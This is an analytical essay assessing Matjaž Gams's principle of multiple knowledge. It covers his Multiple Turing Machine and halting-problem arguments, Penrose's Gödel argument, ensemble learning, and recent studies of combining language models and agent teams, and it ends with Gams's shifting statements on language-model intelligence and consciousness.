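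Wegner's position still has defenders. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* argues that some formalisms are more expressive than Turing machines and so fall outside the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns only what Turing machines can compute. If so, the thesis covers less of what computers do than people often assume, but it would still be true of what it does cover. Gams's claim that humans are stronger computing mechanisms would also still need an example of something that humans can compute and Turing machines cannot.

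### The Multiple Turing Machine

After the book, Gams returned to the computational reading in *The Turing machine may not be the universal machine* (2002). In 2013 he presented the pair of machines from his 2012 lecture, which rewrite each other's programs, as the Multiple Turing Machine. In this design, both machines also receive information from the outside world. According to Gams, present digital computers cannot carry out such multiple computations, so they are weaker in principle than people, although much faster at single operations.

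One can test this by writing down what happens at each step. Let aₜ be the complete state of machine A after t steps, including its program, its tape and the position of its head. Let bₜ be the same for machine B, and let xₜ be whatever arrives from outside at that step. Then

(aₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) = F(aₜ, bₜ, xₜ)

where F is a fixed rule that combines the ordinary workings of the two machines. When A rewrites B's program, it changes some symbols in bₜ, and F covers this like any other change. A single machine can store aₜ and bₜ on one tape, read xₜ and work out F, over and over. It will then do everything that the pair does.

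What the pair can compute therefore depends on x, and in every case a single machine could compute the same things. With no outside information, the starting states a₀ and b₀ determine everything, and the pair is an ordinary computation. If a computable process generates x, a single machine can generate x itself and needs nothing from outside. If x is not computable, it could be, for instance, a list that gives the correct answer to every question of a kind that no Turing machine can answer. The pair could then answer all those questions, but so could one machine that looked them up in the same list.

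Timing does not change this. If A and B run at their own speeds, the result may depend on which writes first, but x can include the order of events. The single machine will need more steps than the pair, which could matter in traffic. But Gams claimed that present computers are too weak however fast they become, so a lack of speed does not support his claim.

His comparison with two people in conversation does not support it either. Conversation often improves people's answers, as one would expect from the general thesis, but this does not show that two people can compute something that no single machine could compute from the same information.

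### No known task

Gams's argument that humans are computationally stronger relied on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can solve it. If one could, someone could use it to write a program P that reads the text of any program, loops forever if that program would stop when given its own text, and otherwise stops. Given its own text, P would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

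In 2013 Gams granted that a Turing machine can solve the halting problem if it receives additional information. But he wrote that in the same circumstances only humans and "hypercomputers" (hypothetical machines stronger than Turing machines) can solve it, and he concluded that humans are computationally stronger than computers. He supported this by saying that some authors had claimed people can solve the problem without the extra information.

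People can see that the instruction "while true, continue" will run forever, but this does not show that they can solve the halting problem. A very simple program can recognize that loop too. To solve the halting problem, a person would have to be right about *every* program, including those that search the whole numbers for a counterexample to a conjecture and stop if they find one. Anyone who could always tell whether these programs stop could settle every such conjecture without a proof, and nobody has shown that people can do this.

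Gams was more careful in his 2012 Slovene lecture, *Alan M. Turing, izumitelj univerzalnega stroja*. He admitted that no one had yet found a task that would show the superiority of his two connected machines over a Turing machine. He saw a similar problem in comparing people with computers. Everyone knows that we are much smarter than the machine, he said, but we cannot find a task that a Turing machine could not in principle solve as well.

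This is a serious admission by his own standard. Gams (2014), in *The Unexpected Hanging Paradox from an AI Viewpoint*, wrote that a single task is enough to prove one mechanism computationally stronger than another if only the first can solve it. Cockshott and Michaelson set a similar test for overthrowing the Church-Turing thesis. A new system should, for instance, decide some problem that is undecidable for Turing machines, and it must be possible to build.

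The accelerating Turing machine, which Gams called the best-known hypercomputer, would meet the requirement of a new task. It takes half as long over each step as over the one before. If the first step takes a microsecond, infinitely many steps take

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 microseconds

so the machine could run any program for an unlimited number of steps and report whether it had stopped. Cockshott and Michaelson object that nobody could build one, since the steps would soon become too short for a signal travelling at the speed of light to get from one part to another. The Multiple Turing Machine has the opposite problem. Anyone can connect two computers and let them rewrite each other's programs, but there is no known task that only they could solve.

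### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose made a more ambitious argument that people can do something computers cannot. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a "Gödel sentence" G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". F cannot prove it, so G(F) is true. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning follows some algorithm. Penrose, extending an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, held that the mathematician could see that the algorithm's Gödel sentence is true, although the algorithm could not prove it. He concluded that human reasoning is not an algorithm.

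The main objection is that a person has to know that F is consistent to assert G(F). A computer can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. David Chalmers argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that many such arguments fail here, because we may be unable to see that the system describing our own reasoning is consistent. Penrose's more careful conclusion is that no formal system *which we can know to be sound* captures our reasoning. This seems correct to Chalmers, but is no threat to AI by itself. Sloman likewise called Penrose's interpretation of the theorem tempting but unjustified.

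In 1995 Gams listed the objection about consistency among several others. He judged Penrose's version an interesting hypothesis that was "not proven", but he also thought some attempts to disprove it had failed. In 2013 he cited Penrose again when he called humans computationally stronger, but he gave no new proof.

The argument would be of limited use to Gams even if it succeeded. Penrose attributed the brain's extra power to quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. If Penrose is right, digital computers cannot be intelligent, but a machine that used these quantum effects might be, even with only one model.

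### Experts, brains and puzzles

Gams also argued by analogy with people. He wrote in 1995 that groups of experts do better than single experts, and that the human race may owe its success to increased multiplicity in the brain. Better decisions by groups support the general thesis, but they cannot show that intelligence requires a group, because each expert is intelligent alone. Gams would reply that every person is already a society of minds, but he has to establish that claim.

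Gams supported the principle with evidence from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Each half can then perceive and respond partly on its own. This is good evidence that human intelligence has separable parts, but much weaker evidence that all intelligence must have them, since evolution may have produced only one of several possible kinds of mind.

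In 2014 Gams applied the idea to single neurons. In the usual simplified model, a neuron outputs 0 or 1, but he held that a neuron with N connections to another neuron has 2ᴺ possible outputs. That is correct only if the connections can carry different signals at once. If they all carry the same 0 or 1, there are only two possible outputs. Even 2ᴺ outputs would not be an obstacle to a digital computer, which can represent them with N bits.

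The same paper gives the example that one and one make two, but a litre of water and a litre of sugar make only about 1.6 litres of liquid. Gams argued that people have no trouble with this because several ways of thinking interact in their heads and propose different answers, from which they select the best. He conceded that contexts would also explain it, with arithmetic applying in one context and the mixing of materials in another. A single program with a rule about when volumes add up would also handle the example. Gams himself wrote that people may get it wrong until they see the experiment or hear the explanation.

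His longer example is the unexpected hanging. A judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged at noon on a weekday of the following week and that the day will be a surprise. The prisoner reasons that the hanging cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday afternoon Friday would be the only day left. With Friday excluded, a Thursday hanging would be no surprise either, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier day. The prisoner concludes that there will be no hanging, so he is surprised when the executioner comes on Wednesday.

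Gams solved the puzzle by treating the judge's sentence as a one-sided contract that allows the prisoner a single prediction, which must come with a certain justification. A prisoner who still has the prediction on Friday can use it and be safe, but one who uses it on Thursday has none left, so the judge may still choose Friday. Friday is therefore impossible only if the prisoner has saved the prediction, and without that condition the reasoning that rules out Thursday fails. The solution works for this contract, but the judge in the story never mentions a limit of one prediction.

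Gams conceded that others had published similar solutions and that finding this one takes no knowledge of AI. He also wrote that an AI machine could evaluate both lines of reasoning, from Friday back to Monday and from Monday forward, and accept the more plausible one without understanding why the other is wrong. This is compatible with the architectural reading, since the machine would compare two approaches. But it counts against using the puzzle to support the computational reading, because an ordinary computer could make the same comparison.

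### Many worlds

The most speculative support comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that all possible outcomes of a quantum event occur, each in its own branch of reality. In 1995 Gams suggested that computing across many universes might give the principle a theoretical background. In his summary of the book, he went further, writing that we travel through a huge number of possible universes, using information from others as well. He gave no mechanism for this and no experiment that could detect it.

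By 2013 Gams described the connection as a strong similarity and noted that no one had confirmed a "super-universe". The similarity does not support the computational reading anyway. Cockshott and Michaelson note that the physicist David Deutsch, whose work Gams had cited for the idea of computing in many universes, showed that quantum computers can compute only the functions that Turing machines can. Quantum computers can be much faster at some tasks, such as breaking certain codes, but Gams never thought speed was what computers lacked.

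## Reception of the book and the record since 2001

Few people seem to have answered these arguments in print. No independent review of *Weak Intelligence* has turned up, though a printed periodical may have carried one. The closest thing to a debate concerns *Mind Versus Computer*, the 1997 collection that Gams co-edited. The web page *Mind Versus Computer, Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?* summarizes its chapters. In these chapters, Ben Goertzel rejected formal logic as a route to human-level intelligence, S. Watt argued for the everyday psychology that children understand without equations, and Gams proposed his AI version of Heisenberg's principle.

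Charles Dunlop reviewed the collection in 2000, and Gams replied two years later in the journal *Minds and Machines* with *The Turing machine may not be the universal machine*. Gams began by saying that anyone who finds it irrelevant whether a Turing machine can model the mind need not read the book, and that anyone who finds it relevant can perhaps skip Dunlop's review. Its abstract misdates the book to 1991. The reply doesn't seem to have started a discussion. The scholarly databases PhilArchive and Crossref list no citations of it, although such databases are incomplete.

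At conferences, people often agreed with Gams but saw no reason to care. He had already written in 1995 that the principle was sometimes getting accepted as "everybody-knew-it-all-the-time". Gams granted that Minsky and Sloman had similar ideas, but he thought that accepting the principle committed people to fundamental changes in computer science and cast doubt on future funding for many research directions. In his summary of the book, he replied that textbooks would need a new chapter, but conceded that there is nothing wrong with the Church-Turing thesis for formal domains.

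His listeners had the stronger argument, because none of the consequences Gams listed follows from the general thesis. A hospital can combine three diagnostic programs on an ordinary computer without any change to the theory of computation, and the field went on to combine programs in roughly this way.

### Ensembles become standard

Three methods made ensembles routine. Leo Breiman's bagging (1996) trains many versions of a model on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting, and his random forests (2001) add random choices of attributes to bagged decision trees. Boosting, which Robert Schapire introduced in 1990 and developed with Yoav Freund, trains models one after another and gives extra weight to the cases earlier models got wrong.

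Breiman started from a resampling technique in statistics and Schapire from a question in learning theory, not from Gams's principle. The clearest sign of Gams's influence is that Ali and Pazzani credited him in 1995. The popular methods also differ from his approach. He combined two programs that represented knowledge in very different ways, whereas a random forest combines hundreds of trees of the same kind, which differ because of chance and the data each is trained on. The general thesis did well, but much of its success came from combining variants of one method.

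### Combining language models

Researchers have since tried the same idea on language models. In one popular design, Mixture-of-Agents, several models each answer a question, and another model reads their answers and writes a final one. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the models need to be different by comparing the usual mixture with a version in which the best single model produced all the answers. Those answers still differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The single-model version scored 6.6 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, and an average of 3.8 points higher on tests that included general knowledge, code and mathematics.

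Li and colleagues found that mixing often lowered the average quality of the answers, and that the final result was very sensitive to quality. This fits the 1991 condition that the other methods must not be much less accurate than the best one. GINESYS had avoided this problem on the primary tumour data because its thresholds let the weak half decide only where it was reliable. An aggregator has to judge reliability from the wording of an answer, and a wrong answer may be as fluent as a right one. The result shows that combining several attempts by one model can work better than combining answers from different models, but it isn't a general refutation of the principle, because Li and colleagues also identified cases in which a mixture of different models could help.

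The condition that models must not be too similar has become harder to meet. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied over 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

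A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three models each answer a share p of questions correctly, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.80 this is 0.896, a gain of almost ten points. Now suppose that on a share c of the questions the three models behave like copies of one another, and are independent on the rest. The gain is then

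(1 − c) × (3p² − 2p³ − p)

With c = 0.6, it falls to just under four points. If each model is right 98 percent of the time, it falls to less than one point. The 60 percent that Elliot Kim and colleagues measured is a different quantity from c, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, voting helps less as language models improve, because it has fewer errors to correct and more of the remaining errors are shared.

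Several models can also divide up the work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of team with a single agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. They ran 180 combinations of team structure, language model and task, with standard tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Teams generally helped little or did harm once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of a task.

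Agents in a team can all run on the same language model, so these results are better evidence about organizing work than about combining different bodies of knowledge. They also bear on the word "reasonable" in Gams's definition, which allows a defender to dismiss any team that fails as unreasonable. Yubin Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to measurable features of the teams and tasks, and it predicted the best structure for 87 percent of held-out configurations. If people can work out beforehand which combinations are reasonable, the general thesis becomes much easier to test. On this evidence, the thesis holds for some kinds of task and fails for others, and "usually" is too strong for the best current models.

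### Would we have noticed?

The strong thesis has fared worse. One of Gams's main reasons for believing it was what he called the empirical argument, which he credited to Dreyfus, Searle and the computing pioneer Maurice Wilkes. Wilkes had written in 1992 that all existing computer systems were totally unintelligent and that intelligence might be out of reach of digital computers. In his summary of the book, Gams added that computer performance doubles every two years, so if computers had been even slightly intelligent ten years earlier, their intelligence should have become clearly noticeable. Ten years of doubling increases performance by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. Nobody could see any intelligence in the computers of 2001, so Gams concluded that the earlier ones had had none.

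The argument assumes that intelligence grows in step with speed. But an ability may require a minimum amount of computing before any program for it becomes practical, and someone also has to invent the program. A 32-fold increase in speed that ends below the minimum will produce no visible gain, and we can't infer from it what the next increase will do. Language models needed fast chips, a huge quantity of digital text and a type of network that researchers introduced only in 2017.

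Gams was probably right about what people could see in 2001, but the observation is out of date. Some of the evidence is in his own lecture slides, *Kako z GPT doseči dvakratno povečanje produktivnosti?* ("How to double productivity with GPT", Gams 2024), which include results that Dragan Gostimirović collected on the first part of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 answered 90.8 percent of the questions correctly and the older GPT-3.5 74.7 percent, with a pass mark of 60. Models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in the leading mathematics contest for school students. The problems were new, so the models could not have copied the solutions, and they had to write full proofs within the contestants' time limit.

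In 2014 Gams wrote that AI systems could not yet understand his explanation of the unexpected hanging, because they did poorly on any task that required real-life semantics. By 2024 he had put the puzzle to ChatGPT and included its answers in his slides. ChatGPT restated the prisoner's reasoning fairly well but did not find the error. It had no information about Gams's solution until he mentioned the journal, and then it found the article. Its performance on the puzzle was mediocre but hardly suggests a general inability to handle meaning.

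Gams's scepticism was better founded for the projects of his own time. Doug Lenat started CYC in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down as logical sentences, about a million of them by 1995. Lenat had predicted that machines would start learning by themselves around 1994. Gams thought that CYC could not produce an intelligent system because it relied on one approach and ignored the cognitive sciences. CYC did not become intelligent, but other systems acquired much of that common sense by applying one learning method to a very large amount of text, which differs from the approach Gams had in mind.

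In the same paper he also doubted that a sufficiently complex neural network would be effectively the same as a human brain, because people can read out all of a network's connections but not a brain's. This difference is real, but it concerns how easily people can inspect the two systems, not what the systems can do.

### One model or many?

Gams proposed in 1995 that weak AI could be refuted by building a single-model system capable of truly intelligent behaviour. He added that an intelligent system would not refute it if all one could say of the system was that it ran on a Turing machine. This qualification protects only the architectural version of the strong thesis. The computational version holds that no ordinary computer can be intelligent, so any intelligent program on ordinary hardware would refute it, however many models the program contained.

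Language models run on ordinary digital hardware. Appealing to interaction with an open environment doesn't help much, because a contestant has the whole Olympiad problem from the start, and Wegner assigned that kind of task to algorithms. A defender of the computational version therefore has to deny that these systems are intelligent.

In 1995 Gams wrote that an intelligent system needs intentionality, consciousness and autonomy as well as multiple knowledge, and that passing the Turing test would not be sufficient. This leaves him some room to deny that current computers are intelligent. But if intelligence requires consciousness, no performance on any task can settle whether a system is intelligent, and his empirical argument fails too, because it depended on people recognizing intelligence when they see it. Gams even wrote that humans would recognize an animal kind of intelligence if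 computers had it. It would be inconsistent to treat the lack of visible intelligence as evidence in 2001 and ignore its presence now.

The architectural version is compatible with an intelligent computer, provided that the program contains many models. It is far from obvious whether a language model contains many, since Gams never gave a rule for counting them.

There is a good case that a language model is a single model, because it is one network with one set of connection strengths, and it writes everything by one procedure, predicting the next piece of text. Developers can train such a network directly, without first building several models and merging them, so if it counts as a single model, it is also a problem for the paradox of multiple knowledge. The paradox holds that learning cannot in general produce so good a single model without multiple models along the way.

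The opposite argument starts with the network's parts. A language model has many layers, each with many components that work in parallel and pass information to the next layer. Some models also contain groups of specialized sub-networks and use only a few at a time. On his web page for the book, Gams wrote that the major power of thinking comes from interactions between multiple subprocesses, and a language model has many such interactions. It has also learned from many authors. An article in Scientific American describes chatbots as mirroring the group of people behind their training data rather than any single person.

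Neither point is convincing by itself. A decision tree trained on many doctors' records is still one decision tree, so having many teachers doesn't make a model multiple. If interacting parts were enough, almost every neural network in 1995 would have qualified. Gams thought then that nearly all computer systems, and most directions in AI, were based on a single model, so he almost certainly wasn't counting every interacting part.

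GINESYS suggests a more useful criterion, that a part of a system counts as a separate model if it can do the task by itself. Either half of GINESYS could diagnose a patient alone, so it contained two models. A layer of a language model cannot answer a question alone, so by this standard an ordinary language model is one model. If it is intelligent, the architectural version of the principle is also false.

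A defender's best reply is probably to point to how the model works through a problem. Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and in it they may try one approach, find a mistake, try another and compare the results. This resembles Gams's 2014 description of human thought, in which different processes propose different solutions and the best one is selected. If that is all the strong thesis requires, language models may support it. But all the approaches come from the same body of knowledge and the same procedure, so the thesis would then be about making several attempts at a problem rather than having several models of it.

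### Gams on language models

Gams welcomed language models early. In March 2023 Kapitanovič (2023) interviewed him for the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* together with Ivan Bratko, who had supervised his doctorate and led his department before him. Gams called ChatGPT a phenomenal achievement and said he had told his students and colleagues to use it whenever they wrote or programmed. He agreed that ChatGPT was not a superintelligence but expected the trend to continue and lead to one, a prediction Bratko called nonsense.

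Bratko and Gams disagreed about ChatGPT, which is curious given what Gams had written earlier. Bratko described ChatGPT as a splendid facade with no real content behind it. He said it had no explicit representation of meaning and that more data would not supply one. He mentioned that it could place the water level in a vessel above the rim. He thought it sensible to combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge, which is close to the idea behind GINESYS, although he had seen no breakthrough from such combinations yet. Gams replied that GPT-4 already reasoned twice as well and that critics should wait a few years. He also expected computing power to keep growing exponentially for decades. In 2001 he had attributed much the same advice, to wait for faster computers, to the supporters of strong AI.

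He did not mention multiple knowledge in the interview, and he may not have seen any conflict. He might think that language models are already multiple, or that superintelligence will need a different design, but no statement by him on either point has been found. Later that year, Ciglarič and Gams (2023) wrote in *Foreword*, the introduction to a conference they had organized, that generative AI had made significant progress towards superintelligence.

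His statements on consciousness are harder to reconcile. With Sebastjan Kramar, he assessed ChatGPT against the five axioms of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's information forms a unified whole. According to the abstract, which Gams reproduced in his 2024 slides, ChatGPT did better than earlier AI systems in some respects but fell significantly short of consciousness. It came close to passing the Turing test with naive users, but experts could easily spot its limits. *Passing the Turing Test* (2025) extends this analysis to GPT-4.5 and adds criteria from a second theory of consciousness. But in *Intelligent Revolution*, in autumn 2024, Gams (2024) described the emergence of human-like properties "such as consciousness" as already observed in advanced GPT models.

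In their abstract, Gams and Kramar also call ChatGPT and similar systems highly advanced and intelligent tools. In 1995 Gams had described computers as totally unintelligent and listed consciousness among the things an intelligent system must have. If a tool can be intelligent without being conscious, he has dropped the consciousness requirement, which was the easiest ground for denying that language models meet the first half of his test. In his slides, he describes such a system as the knowledge of the entire web joined in one deep neural network.
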